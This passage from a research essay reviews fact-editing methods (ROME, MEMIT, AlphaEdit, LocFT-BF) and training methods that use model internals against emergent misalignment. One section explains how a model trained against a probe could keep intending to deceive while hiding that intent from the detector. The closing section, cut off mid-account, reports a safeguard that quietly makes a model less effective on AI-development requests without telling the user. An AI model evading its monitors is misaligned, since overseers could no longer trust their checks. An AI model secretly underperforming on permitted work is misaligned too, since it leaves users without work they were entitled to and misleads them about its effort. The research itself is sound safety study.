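The key (0, 1) is at right angles to the edited key, (1, 0), so its value stays the same. The key (1, 1) overlaps with the edited key, so its value changes unintentionally. If (1, 0) stands for the Space Needle and (1, 1) for another Seattle landmark, moving the Space Needle to Paris also changes the value stored for the other landmark.

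The covariance can reduce this spillover for common keys. Suppose the two entries of ordinary keys tend to be large together, so that C has 1s on its diagonal and 0.8 elsewhere. Then W′x = x + (x₁ − 0.8x₂)(−1, 1), and (1, 1) moves only to (0.8, 1.2). But (0, 1) now moves to (0.8, 0.2), because the formula has shifted the spillover towards keys that are rarer in the sample.

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements to insert, for example that Pierre Curie worked in medicine. The table gives percentages for GPT-2 XL. An edit succeeds if the false answer becomes more probable than the true one. For similar subjects, the true answer must remain more probable.

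| Method | Edited statement | Paraphrases | Similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

This was a strong result for a hand-designed method in 2022. Fine-tuning either spread the change to similar subjects or failed on paraphrases, and ROME largely avoided both problems. However, the paper presented ROME as a tool for understanding models, not for maintaining them. ROME edits one fact at a time and in only one direction, so "the Space Needle is in Seattle" and "the landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need separate edits.

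### From one fact to thousands

Later that year, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended the idea to many facts at once. Their method, MEMIT, stacks the new keys into a matrix K and the required changes into a matrix R, and changes the weights by

R Kᵀ (C₀ + K Kᵀ)⁻¹

C₀ is the covariance of ordinary keys multiplied by a hand-chosen number, typically 15,000, that sets how much the old memories count. ROME stores the new value exactly, whereas MEMIT uses the compromise with the smallest squared error, as *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) points out. In the two-dimensional case, with C₀ equal to the identity, MEMIT moves the value for (1, 0) only halfway, to (0.5, 0.5). MEMIT also spreads each change over several layers, which are layers 3 to 8 in the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J.

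After 10,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J, MEMIT succeeded on 98.9% of the edited statements and 88.6% of paraphrases, but accuracy on similar subjects fell from 83.5% to 73.7%. ROME, applied to one fact after another, began to degrade at 32 edits. By 10,000 edits it scored about 50% on all three measures, which is chance level for choosing between the two answers. Fine-tuning succeeded on 99.4% of the statements but made the model's text badly repetitive.

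Meng and colleagues asked whether methods based on interpretability might become "a commonplace alternative to traditional opaque fine-tuning approaches". Three years later, Panickssery asked nearly the opposite question. Later work went against Meng and colleagues' hope in several ways.

### Whether the located layer is the best one to edit

If causal tracing finds where a model stores a fact, editing should work best there. Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), using 652 facts that GPT-J gave correctly. For each fact, they measured the tracing effect and the success of a ROME edit at each of several layers.

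Tracing effects and edit success were almost unrelated. At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, stronger tracing effects went with slightly worse edits (a correlation of −0.13), and at most layers the correlation was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%.

ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation among the other layers for tracing to predict. But the finding also held when the team scored paraphrases and similar subjects, and when they used MEMIT or fine-tuning instead of ROME. Even when they redesigned the task to resemble causal tracing as closely as possible, tracing explained only about 3% more of the variation.

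Hase and colleagues suggest that layers add information to the residual stream gradually, so a change at one layer can override what several others contribute. They also acknowledge that tracing drew attention to the last token of the subject, where ROME works better than at other tokens. Tracing therefore helped find a good general setting, but it didn't show where to edit any particular fact. Trying every layer on a sample of facts would have found a good layer without a theory of how the model stores facts.

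Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, adapted a training method to find the best possible edit at any chosen location in a model. In their example, the best edits at random locations could work as well as aligning the whole model. So a successful edit is little or no evidence that the edited part held the behaviour before. ROME's formula can still be useful, but its success doesn't confirm the theory that led to it, and that theory was what set ROME apart from fine-tuning one layer.

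### Many edits in sequence

Facts change continually, so a developer would have to edit the same model repeatedly. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) tested ROME and MEMIT by making many edits to GPT-J, one at a time. As the edits accumulated, both methods increasingly altered facts about subjects similar to the edited ones. ROME kept inserting new facts perfectly until the model suddenly collapsed. The model also forgot almost three times as many earlier edits with ROME as with MEMIT.

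Part of the reason is that each edit starts from weights that earlier edits have changed. *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026) analyses ROME's update with C set to the identity, as in the example above, and finds that the squared size of the edited matrix grows exponentially with the number of edits. If each edit increased the squared size by 1%, it would be 2.7 times its original value after 100 edits and about 21,000 times after 1,000.

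The most influential repair is AlphaEdit, published in 2025. It allows only changes at right angles to a set of protected keys. In the two-dimensional case, protecting (1, 1) changes the update to W′x = x + (x₁ − x₂)(−1, 1). This edits (1, 0) as intended and leaves (1, 1) alone, but it moves (0, 1) to (1, 0). Real layers have thousands of dimensions and so much more room for edits, though protecting more keys still leaves fewer directions available. *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) explains that researchers also have to estimate the protected directions from a finite sample of keys, so edits still cause some damage, which accumulates.

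Later tests partly support AlphaEdit. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026) largely confirmed that it avoids the rapid collapse seen with ROME and MEMIT. But the original tests stopped at 3,000 edits. The new study continued to 10,000 and found that several general abilities declined steadily after roughly 5,000 to 7,000. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) reports a worse outcome for Llama 3, whose general language abilities collapsed over 10,000 edits.

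The result also depends on the text used to estimate the covariance. In *Moir* (2026), AlphaEdit was stable on OLMo 2 and Llama 3 with the usual Wikipedia sample. On Qwen3, the same sample reduced mathematics and programming scores to nearly zero, while a different covariance estimate kept them close to normal.

Some of the problems with editing facts in sequence are avoidable. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) derives an update rule for AlphaEdit that, taking each fact's key and required change as given, produces the same weights whether the edits are made one by one or all together. The order of edits then no longer matters, but a large batch can still damage the model. Researchers have responded to each failure of editing with another hand-designed constraint or correction, which resembles Sutton's account of built-in knowledge making systems more complicated.

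### Letting the edited model answer freely

Reported success rates were too high even for single edits. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) took questions that a model had answered wrongly, edited in the right answers one at a time, and asked the questions again as an ordinary user might. Averaged over six methods, the edited Llama-2-7b-chat answered 38.5% correctly, compared with about 96% reported in earlier tests.

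The new questions were a little harder, but most of the gap came from the scoring. The usual tests fed the model the correct answer token by token while it responded, a practice called teacher forcing, so an early mistake could not lead to others. They also cut off the output at the length of the correct answer. When the model had to stop by itself, it often kept going. One edited model, asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, repeated "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" over and over. Another said that April Fools' Day falls on "April 1st", then added that it ends at noon on April 2nd.

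On Llama-3-8B, ROME's success rate was 95.4% with the output cut to the right length and 47.8% without the cut. Adding a task instruction to the prompt raised the second figure to 55.6%, probably because it helped the model stop generating.

The team then made 1,000 edits, one fact at a time. The six methods averaged 9.3%. A fine-tuning baseline called FT-M did best, at 40.5%, while neither ROME nor MEMIT exceeded 0.2% on any of the three models. MEMIT did much better when it received all the edits in one batch, as its designers intended, but no method that could take batches reached 30% that way. The study did not include AlphaEdit.

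*Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) raises a further doubt by testing edited models on negated questions. If an edit has taught a model that someone speaks English, the model should not answer "English" when asked which language that person does not speak. The paper concludes from such tests that most of the apparent success of editing comes from shortcuts, in which the edit ties the subject to the new answer regardless of what the question means. Tests with only affirmative questions cannot detect these shortcuts.

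### Fine-tuning done in the ordinary way

Editing papers usually included fine-tuning as a weak baseline, but there were early signs that the comparison was unfair. In MEMIT's own test of 10,000 real-world facts, simple fine-tuning beat ROME. *Model Editing by Standard Fine-Tuning* (2024) reported that two small changes to the training let fine-tuning match or beat specialised editors on large sets of facts.

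Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, found that the main fault was the order of training. Editing researchers had trained on one fact until the model knew it, then moved on to the next and never returned. Ordinary training goes through the whole set repeatedly, in small batches. In a test with 1,000 facts split into five groups, a model trained in the old order retained 51% of the facts in the first group and 96% of those in the last. With the ordinary order, it retained 97% to 99% of the facts in every group. Correcting the order alone raised the success rate of FT-M on Mistral-7B from 41.1% to 100%.

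The team also searched for the best place to train Llama-3-8B, trying five parts of each of its 32 layers, or 160 locations. Training at nearly every location could teach the model the new facts, which supports Hase and colleagues, but the locations differed in how well the edits carried over to paraphrases and how much they harmed other abilities. The resulting method, LocFT-BF, trains one chosen part of one layer in the ordinary way. The table shows results after 3,000 edits from the ZsRE dataset, with the models answering freely. RLEdit uses a separate trained network to predict weight changes, and UltraEdit is another fast editor.

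| Method | Llama-3-8B, new facts (%) | Llama-3-8B, paraphrases (%) | Llama-3-8B, general ability (%) | Mistral-7B, new facts (%) | Qwen2.5-7B, new facts (%) | Seconds per edit on Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 26.2 | 23.3 | 25.7 | 24.3 | 39.6 | 9.90 |
| AlphaEdit | 64.5 | 40.6 | 54.7 | 3.3 | 2.7 | 12.31 |
| RLEdit | 66.7 | 59.4 | 57.4 | 26.1 | 54.6 | 0.58 |
| UltraEdit | 34.9 | 22.7 | 55.9 | 40.4 | 40.1 | 0.22 |
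| LocFT-BF | 99.0 | 75.8 | 57.0 | 98.9 | 98.9 | 0.27 |

LocFT-BF barely reduced Llama-3-8B's general ability score, which was 57.3% before any edits. The method also worked for 100,000 edits to the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, which learned 99.8% of the facts while its general ability score fell from 64.8% to 62.5%.

This is close to the pattern Sutton describes. The method based on a theory of the network worked best in 2022 on small editing jobs, but ordinary training did better once the number of edits grew and researchers set it up properly. The search over locations used trial and error instead of causal tracing. However, people still had to find the fault in the old baseline. This paper and *The Mirage of Model Editing* also have the same lead author, so an independent comparison would be valuable.

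Fine-tuning was also weaker on paraphrases than on the original questions. On CounterFact, only 11.8% of LocFT-BF's edits to Qwen2.5-7B carried over to paraphrases, compared with 40.9% for MEMIT, which trains with varied openings before each prompt. Yang and colleagues report that LocFT-BF overtakes MEMIT and AlphaEdit when it uses the same kind of variation. With 1,000 ZsRE edits, LocFT-BF's success on paraphrases fell from 83.4% on Qwen2.5-7B to under 70% on Qwen2.5-72B, although the team had searched for the best location only in the smaller model.

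*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) gives more recent support for editing. It studies models that fill in hidden tokens instead of always writing from left to right. When both methods did about equal damage to unrelated knowledge, facts edited with a version of MEMIT carried over to paraphrases much better than facts taught by fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes. That kind of fine-tuning had already done poorly on paraphrases in 2022, so the result doesn't show that editing would beat LocFT-BF.

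### Looking facts up instead

Instead of editing the weights, a developer can keep new facts in a database and have a program put the relevant ones into the prompt. This is called retrieval-augmented generation, or retrieval. *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs* (Thede, Roth and colleagues, 2025) compared it with editing on more than 500,000 questions drawn from five months of real changes in 2024 to Wikidata, a public database of facts. Editing methods performed poorly at that volume. Retrieval could do better, and so could continual fine-tuning combined with model merging, which averages the weights of different versions of a model.

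Editing papers do not always compare editing with retrieval or with supplying facts in the prompt. *Capacity Allocation at the Source* (2026) leaves out retrieval because it doesn't change the model's parameters and so isn't "genuine parameter editing". *The Mirage of Model Editing* also excludes methods that supply facts in the prompt, though it concedes that they may answer questions better. Excluding these methods is reasonable in a study of how weights store facts, but a developer who only needs correct answers has no reason to exclude them.

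Retrieval also has drawbacks. It adds computation to every answer and can fail when a question requires combining several facts. *MedKIT* (Thede, Atri and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 methods, including editing, further training and retrieval, on 283 recent findings about cancer treatments. With most methods, the models could repeat an update, such as that one drug combination works less well than another, and recognise it in different words. They were less reliable when the question named the treatments in reverse order. None of the methods meaningfully improved the models' reasoning from the new finding or their treatment recommendations. The models had only 4 or 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may make better use of a fact in the prompt.

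### Where editing still has a case

The best remaining argument for editing applies when very few facts need to change. In the single-edit tests of *The Mirage of Model Editing*, with models answering freely, ROME beat FT-M in five of nine combinations of model and dataset. The later improvement to fine-tuning can't change this much, because with only one fact, training on each fact in turn is the same as going through the whole set. A better choice of layer might still help FT-M.

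The fact that ROME and MEMIT need little data is a weaker argument for them. They need one statement of each new fact, plus general text to estimate the covariance, but LocFT-BF also learned each fact from a single question and answer. ROME and MEMIT would have an advantage here if they generalized better from that one example, but the evidence from paraphrases is mixed.

Which method is faster depends on how the changes arrive. On a large set, LocFT-BF was about 45 times faster per edit than AlphaEdit. But if a developer used LocFT-BF to retrain on all the facts so far whenever a new one came in, and the time grew in proportion to the number of facts, 1,000 updates would take about 37 hours at 0.27 seconds per fact. AlphaEdit would need about 3.4 hours. Collecting the facts into batches of 100 would cut the retraining to about 25 minutes, so AlphaEdit is faster only when each correction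 has to take effect immediately.

An edit is also easy to trace and undo, in principle. To change one fact, ROME adds a product of two vectors to the weights, which a developer can store with a note of its purpose and later subtract. Fine-tuning on 1,000 facts produces a single change that mixes them all. However, subtracting an old ROME edit may have side effects if later edits were computed with it in place. Retrieval offers the same control more simply, because each fact has its own database entry that anyone can read, correct or delete.

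## Experiments that use internal features during training

ROME and its successors compute new weights with a formula, while other methods train the model by gradient descent and use knowledge of its internals to influence what it learns. Goodfire's answer to the bitter lesson depends on methods like these.

These experiments address the problem Goodfire starts from, that data teach a model more than the developer intended. An extreme case is emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow bad examples makes a model behave badly in general. In the original demonstration in 2025, models fine-tuned on 6,000 examples of insecure code praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked about unrelated topics. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) points out that any company that lets customers fine-tune its models faces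 this risk, because a customer can cause it by accident and the training data may look harmless.

### Adding the unwanted trait on purpose

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic proposed preventative steering, which adds a vector for an unwanted trait while the model trains and removes it afterwards. The vector, called a persona vector, is a difference between mean activations. To make a persona vector for evil, Kaczér and colleagues had a model answer the same questions under an "evil" and a "helpful" system prompt, and kept only the questions where a judge model confirmed that the answers differed as intended.

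Adding an "evil" vector to a model's activations during training can help prevent the model from becoming evil. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that with the vector added, the model doesn't need to move in that direction to fit the data. Suppose the training answers fit best when the activations have a component of 5 along the evil direction, and the model starts at 1. If the vector adds the other 4, the model can fit the answers without learning that shift itself.

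| Added during training | Component when training starts | Change the weights must make | Component after removing the vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | +4 | 5 |
| +4 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| +6 | 7 | −2 | −1 |
| −4 | −3 | +8 | 9 |

With +4, the vector already fits the data, so training doesn't change the weights in this direction. Steering away from the trait, as in the last row, makes training compensate by pushing the weights toward it, which leaves the finished model worse than ordinary training would. This reversal also occurs in real networks, although they can fit data in many other ways. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports that steering away from the bad persona while training on bad medical advice made the misalignment spread further. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) cites a similar result in a 7-billion-parameter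 model, where broad misalignment rose from 24% to 51%, though with only one run per condition.

### The same idea in words, and better data

Inoculation prompting serves the same purpose using only text. The developer adds an instruction to misbehave to the training prompts and leaves it out when the model is in use. Because the instruction already accounts for the bad answers, training is less likely to make the model misbehave by default.

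Two teams published papers with the main title *Inoculation Prompting* in October 2025. *Inoculation Prompting: Eliciting traits from LLMs during training can suppress them at test-time* found that adding the single sentence "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts substantially lowered emergent misalignment in three settings, while the models still learned the narrow task from the data. *Inoculation Prompting* by Wichers and colleagues argues that the method is easier to adopt than preventative steering because it changes only the prompts.

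Kaczér and colleagues compared both methods with two other kinds of defence. One is a penalty on predictions that differ from those of the original model, known as a KL penalty. The other mixes ordinary, harmless examples into the training data, either at random or by a score:

score = (misaligned models' loss − original model's loss) / original model's loss

Each example's score is the misaligned models' loss on the answer minus the original model's loss, so losses of 1.5 and 1.0 give a score of 0.5. A model would predict high-scoring examples badly if it became misaligned, so training on them discourages misalignment. The team trained the misaligned models on other datasets, to imitate a customer whose data nobody has seen. They also discarded refusals, which had made the trained model's answers less coherent.

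The table gives percentages of answers from Qwen2.5-7B, averaged over four bad datasets covering code, law, medicine and security. Both data methods added 5% more examples.

| Training method | Misaligned, general questions | Incoherent, general questions | Misaligned, the dataset's own subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 18.8 | 18.1 | 35.7 |
| KL penalty | 1.6 | 1.3 | 19.2 |
| Preventative steering | 0.8 | 4.1 | 22.8 |
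| Inoculation prompting | 11.5 | 14.0 | 34.6 |
| Random harmless data | 2.2 | 18.5 | 35.5 |
| Selected harmless data | 1.0 | 13.4 | 36.3 |

Preventative steering gave the lowest broad misalignment and far more coherent answers than the data methods. But selected data did nearly as well on misalignment without steering the model. Kaczér and colleagues prefer selected data, partly because they count a high figure in the last column as good, since it shows that the defence hasn't stopped the model from learning the specific lesson in the data. A developer who never wanted the bad advice wouldn't see a high figure as good. Each figure comes from a single run, and selected data is the team's own method.

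Preventative steering did no damage on harmless tasks in supervised fine-tuning. Models trained with it answered 48.8% of questions in Faroese correctly, against 41.6% with ordinary fine-tuning. They also learned arithmetic with swapped operators about as well as usual, while models trained with the KL penalty did not learn it at all. Kaczér and colleagues did not test steering after training for comparison. They note that another team reduced misalignment by about 85% by steering SAE features after training, compared with about 95% for preventative steering, but the models and data differed.

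Preventative steering failed in reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy on maths problems from 66.3% to 90.7%. With an evil vector at a strength of 1, accuracy stayed at 66.0%, and at a strength of 5 it fell to 38.3%. This is probably because the model learns from attempts it writes while the vector is disturbing it, whereas in supervised fine-tuning the answers already exist. The unwanted trait alone can't explain this, since a model trained with an inoculation prompt reached 91.0%. The failure matters for the dispute over the bitter lesson because reinforcement learning is where developers can most easily turn more computation into better models.

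The text and data methods also have a weakness, since they can leave misalignment that reappears when the context contains certain cues. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) finds this for mixing in harmless data, fine-tuning on harmless data afterwards, and inoculation prompting. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that a prompt is better at bringing the behaviour back when it produces activations similar to those under the inoculation prompt. Textual similarity between the prompts was a weaker predictor, so access to the internals could help a developer find dangerous cues even after training with a purely textual method.

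*Conditional misalignment* leaves out preventative steering because developers don't commonly use it in production. It does cite an earlier study that found inoculation prompting cut emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in reinforcement learning and recommended it for production training.

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) suggests why extra data helps. It found that narrow training shifted the activations of 33 models in a nearly constant way, even when they processed unrelated text. Adding more of that shift makes a model write text resembling its training data. The shift is a steering vector that nobody designed, much like the near-constant push Wang and colleagues found in their LoRAs. Mixing unrelated text into the training data mostly removed the shift, but in some cases it also made the narrow training less effective.

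### Removing a direction during training

Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, removes an unwanted direction from the activations throughout training. For a direction u of length 1, each activation h becomes

h′ = h − (h·u)u

If u = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (5, 0), then h·u = 3. Subtracting the component of h along u gives h′ = (5, 0) − (1.8, 2.4) = (3.2, −2.4), which has no component along u. Because that component is removed during training, it has no effect on the loss, and the loss gradient doesn't push the weights to strengthen it. After training, the developer stops removing the component and uses the model normally.

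The candidate directions come from SAEs or from principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most. Someone then has to decide which directions represent unwanted concepts. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* summarises the results, reporting that with principal components the method reduced emergent misalignment from insecure code about tenfold in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and about sixfold in a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model.

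The effect of blocking features depends heavily on the choice of concept. *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (2026) blocked SAE features while fine-tuning a small medical model. Blocking features for artefacts in the records improved its predictions over standard fine-tuning, while blocking the same number of features related to mortality made them worse. The benefit therefore came from knowing which features were irrelevant. This knowledge helps when the data contain a misleading pattern that a doctor can recognise, but using it means depending on expert judgement, which Sutton warns about.

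Nadaf ran an independent test on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. To find the directions, Nadaf had the model, before any training on bad data, read identical answers after two system prompts, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as careful. Because the answers were identical, the difference in activations came from how the model represented the speaker. The directions for four unrelated subjects overlapped far more than expected by chance.

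| Intervention | Broadly misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning on bad data | 27.7% |
| Removing random directions during training | 27.5% |
| Removing the persona directions during training | 0.0% |

Removing the persona directions only after training, while the model wrote its answers, eliminated 36% of the misalignment. Intervening during training was therefore much more effective than ordinary steering with the same directions.

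But the model also stopped giving the narrow bad advice it was trained to give. Nadaf's measure of this fell from 0.902 to 0.000. The measure uses the same alignment scores as the main result, so it was bound to fall if all answers became well behaved, and it doesn't show how much else the model failed to learn. Reckless advice on one subject may be part of the same reckless persona, in which case no method could keep the advice and remove the persona. The test covered only one model.

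### Blocking the gradient

In Goodfire's pirate example, the model should learn the maths but not the style, which requires finer control. The company used an SAE to break the training signal into labelled features. At each token, it took the dot product of a feature's direction with the gradient in the residual stream and multiplied the result by the feature's activation. Averaging this over all tokens gives a rough estimate of how training on the example would affect each feature. Besides maths and pirates, the features included encouraging language and phrases beginning with "So".

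Goodfire writes that subtracting the pirate directions from the gradient and training on the rest fails, because training on the data still rewards pirate talk and the model learns another way to produce it. For example, a model might talk like a pirate whenever the sum of two numbers in its activations exceeds 5. If the developer blocks training from raising the first number, training can still raise the second until the sum exceeds 5.

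Nadaf's experiments partly support this. Removing the persona directions from the gradient, instead of from the activations, left broad misalignment at 26.6%, compared with 26.7% without the filter. But the reason may differ from Goodfire's. Nadaf found that these directions, when translated into weight changes, overlapped with the actual misalignment update no more than expected by chance. The filter may therefore have blocked the wrong changes, so the model would not have needed to work around it. When Nadaf instead blocked the weight directions that fine-tuned models had used, misalignment fell only slightly, from 22.6% to 20.9% of judged answers, and the model became much worse at portraying a bad character on request.

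Goodfire says that other algorithms can separate the maths from the style, but its essay gives no measurements for the pirate example. Goodfire also concedes that ordinary data would solve the problem. A developer could generate maths solutions in plain English, or train the model to prefer plain solutions over pirate ones. Goodfire claims that selecting lessons inside the training loop avoids the need for new data for each unwanted lesson. That could be valuable when nobody knows in advance what a dataset will teach, but the pirate example can't show this because it is a toy problem that is easy to fix with data.

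### Giving a lesson its own place in the network

Gradient routing, one of the methods that inspired Goodfire, lets the model learn the unwanted lesson but confines it to a chosen part of the network. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) does this by multiplying the gradients by a mask that depends on the training example. If an example would change two groups of weights by 0.4 and −0.2, a mask of (0, 1) leaves the first unchanged and changes the second by −0.2. The model still uses both groups to make predictions.

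In their simplest test, a small network compressed images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and reconstructed the images from them. The team sent the gradients for digits 0–4 to one half of those numbers and the gradients for 5–9 to the other. A separate decoder that received only the second half could reconstruct 5–9 but produced nearly the same blur for every digit from 0 to 4.

The team then trained a language model with 303 million parameters and confined learning about the token "California" to a single coordinate of the residual stream in layers 6 to 18. Tokens such as "Sacramento" and "Oregon" also became associated with that coordinate, although the team had applied no mask to them. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption. Adding one number to the coordinate was enough to steer the model towards writing about California.

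Absorption is the main reason to prefer routing to data filtering, which leaves unwanted examples out of training. Suppose a developer wants a model with no knowledge of forests, but the developer has labelled only half of the forest stories. Filtering removes that half, and the model learns about forests from the rest. With routing, training on the labelled stories builds up knowledge of forests in a few extra neurons. The model may then use those neurons for the unlabelled stories too, because the neurons are already useful. The developer deletes them after training.

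Cloud and colleagues tested this on children's stories with a model of 28 million parameters. They treat filtering with complete labels as the gold standard, but when only some of the data was labeled, their method beat every alternative, including filtering. The largest model they tried had 0.7 billion parameters.

A person using this method chooses the examples and the part of the network. They don't need a theory of where the model would have stored the knowledge, as ROME did, because any spare neurons will do. This fits Sutton's argument much better, since the model still learns how to represent the knowledge during training. The drawback is that the developer must plan for the removal before training the model, and must have at least some labels for whatever they will later want to remove.

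### Rewards from a probe

Goodfire's most substantial results come from reducing hallucinations. A developer could do this with ordinary reinforcement learning by having a strong model check every claim on the web, but this is slow and expensive. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, replace most of the checking with probes:

1. Gemma-3-12B-IT writes long answers to factual questions, drawn from a set of about 20,000. Gemini 2.5 Pro picks out the checkable claims and labels them true or false with the help of web search.
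2. Probes learn from these labels to find claims in Gemma's activations and predict which ones are false.
3. When a probe flags a claim, the model being trained has to maintain, retract or correct it.
4. Two more probes score the retractions and corrections. They read the activations of a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processes the text, and the score becomes part of the reward. The copy also judges whether the text is legible and on topic.

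The system reduced hallucinations by 58% when it chose the best of 32 candidates for each correction. Of these 58 points, 10 come from the trained model making fewer false claims on its own, and 13 come from corrections that repair a false claim. The other 35 come from inserting the corrections into the answer as the model writes it, which seems to reduce false claims in the rest of the answer.

Much of this reduction doesn't require the reinforcement learning. The original Gemma already achieved a reduction of roughly 31% with the same probes and with corrections inserted as it wrote. The probes caught only 56% of the trained model's hallucinations, and the model properly fixed or retracted 58% of the ones they caught, so it dealt with about a third of its hallucinations.

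Side effects were small. A general-knowledge score fell from 69.2% to 67.2%, and scores on the other benchmarks changed by a point or less. The trained model made as many factual claims as before, about 63 per answer, so it had not simply become evasive.

The cost argument is stronger. Computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps with probes cost about $3,818, and Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Gemini with web search would have cost $344,064. The lower figure excludes the cost of the Gemini labels used to train the probes. The team did not report a model trained on Gemini's rewards, so it isn't clear how much quality is lost by using the cheaper ones.

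They did compare the probes with prompting Gemma to grade its own corrections from 1 to 10. Using the probes to choose the best of 256 candidates gave a success rate nearly 15 percentage points higher than using Gemma's grades. This is the best support in these experiments for using internals at all, since Gemma's activations held information about its mistakes that prompting did not extract.

The method also improved with more computation, both from more training steps and from more candidates per correction. People chose the target behaviour and details such as a 60:40 balance between corrections and retractions, but the probes learned what to look for from labelled examples. This method fits Sutton's argument better than Goodfire's other ideas do. The evidence comes from tests on one 12-billion-parameter model by the company that developed the method. The same Gemini-based pipeline supplied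 the training labels and graded the results, so if the pipeline consistently gets some kind of claim wrong, the model could learn its errors and still score well.

### Training on the signal used for checking

Many safety researchers distrust training on internal features, which the field calls "The Most Forbidden Technique". The LessWrong post *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* explains their worry. If a developer penalises bad thoughts detected in a model's activations, the model could learn to have the same thoughts in a form the detector misses, and the detector would no longer be useful. Suppose a probe reads the first number in an activation, and a model intending to deceive has the activation (3, 0). Training against the probe could make the model honest, or it could change the activation to (0, 3), so that the model still intends to deceive but the probe reads 0.

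Goodfire accepts that simple versions of the technique fail in this way, and uses the frozen copy to address the problem. The reward depends on how the copy represents the student model's text, so the student can't raise it just by rearranging its own activations. This removes the easiest way to get an undeserved reward, but the student can still get one by writing something false that the copy represents as a good correction, as it could with any imperfect judge.

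Prasad and colleagues found that the reward probes ranked corrections equally well when they read the trained model's activations instead of the copy's, so training had not made them less accurate at this. The probes that detect hallucinations also kept working, but that is weaker evidence because they never supplied the reward. Training lasted 360 steps, and the team says further optimisation might teach a model to evade the probes.

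A related objection is that developers will need interpretability tools to check whether a finished model is safe, and a tool already used in training can't provide an independent check. A commenter on *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, a post by the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, makes this argument against Goodfire. The objection applies even if the model never learns to cheat, because a developer who keeps adjusting the training until an SAE shows nothing wrong has selected the model based on its SAE results.

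Goodfire proposes using different tools for training and testing. Training tools have to run constantly, so they must use little compute, as SAEs do. A single test before release can use tools that need more compute, such as AI agents that investigate the model at length. Goodfire says that this is hypothetical, and that its most successful tools share an assumption about how models represent concepts, so a model that evaded one might evade the others. The proposal works better if the tests also cover behaviour. Kaczér and colleagues and Nadaf evaluated their models' written answers, so a model that was still evil but no longer detected by a persona vector would have scored badly.

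Nanda thinks research on using model internals in training is worth doing. He includes any such use, from adding a probe's score to the loss to using it as a reward. These methods differ a lot in how directly they teach a model to hide. He also writes that they would be "a massive pain to use in current frontier model training stacks", so he sees them as a longer-term bet with no imminent benefit or risk.

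## Reports from models in use and from pre-release tests

Steering a finished model by adding a vector to its internals is easier than using internals to train the largest models, which Nanda may be right to call awkward. Anthropic has steered its commercial models this way since 2024. Its accounts show that it found uses for steering and thought them worth the effort. They give much less evidence about whether a prompt or further training would have worked better, because developers rarely publish a comparison.

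### Golden Gate Claude

In 2024 Anthropic found millions of features in its model Claude 3 Sonnet, including one that became active when the input mentioned or showed the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* describes how the company increased the strength of this feature and let the public talk to the altered model for 24 hours.

The model brought the bridge into most of its answers. When someone asked how to spend $10, it recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. When asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that couldn't wait to cross the bridge. In *Golden Gate Claude*, the programmer Simon Willison reports that he asked for names for a pet pelican and the first suggestion was "Golden Gate". A commenter on *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* recalls that the model often tried to talk about something else and sometimes briefly succeeded.

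Golden Gate Claude worked well as a demonstration. It showed that the feature influenced what the model wrote, and Anthropic stressed that it had neither told the model to play a part nor fine-tuned it. The method had little to offer as a way of controlling a product, because a prompt can also make a chatbot obsessed with a bridge, and prompts did far better than SAE features on such concepts in AxBench. The change also made most answers worse. When asked how to spend $10, for example, the model suggested paying the bridge toll. Anthropic called it a research demonstration only, and hoped that further work on features for things like deception and dangerous code would make models safer.

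### A safeguard that lasted two days

The clearest public statement about steering in a product came two years later, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a system card, a document describing the model and its tests. In the first version of the card, Anthropic announced a safeguard against requests for help building frontier language models, such as designing the systems that train them. The safeguard would make Fable 5 less effective on these requests without telling the user.

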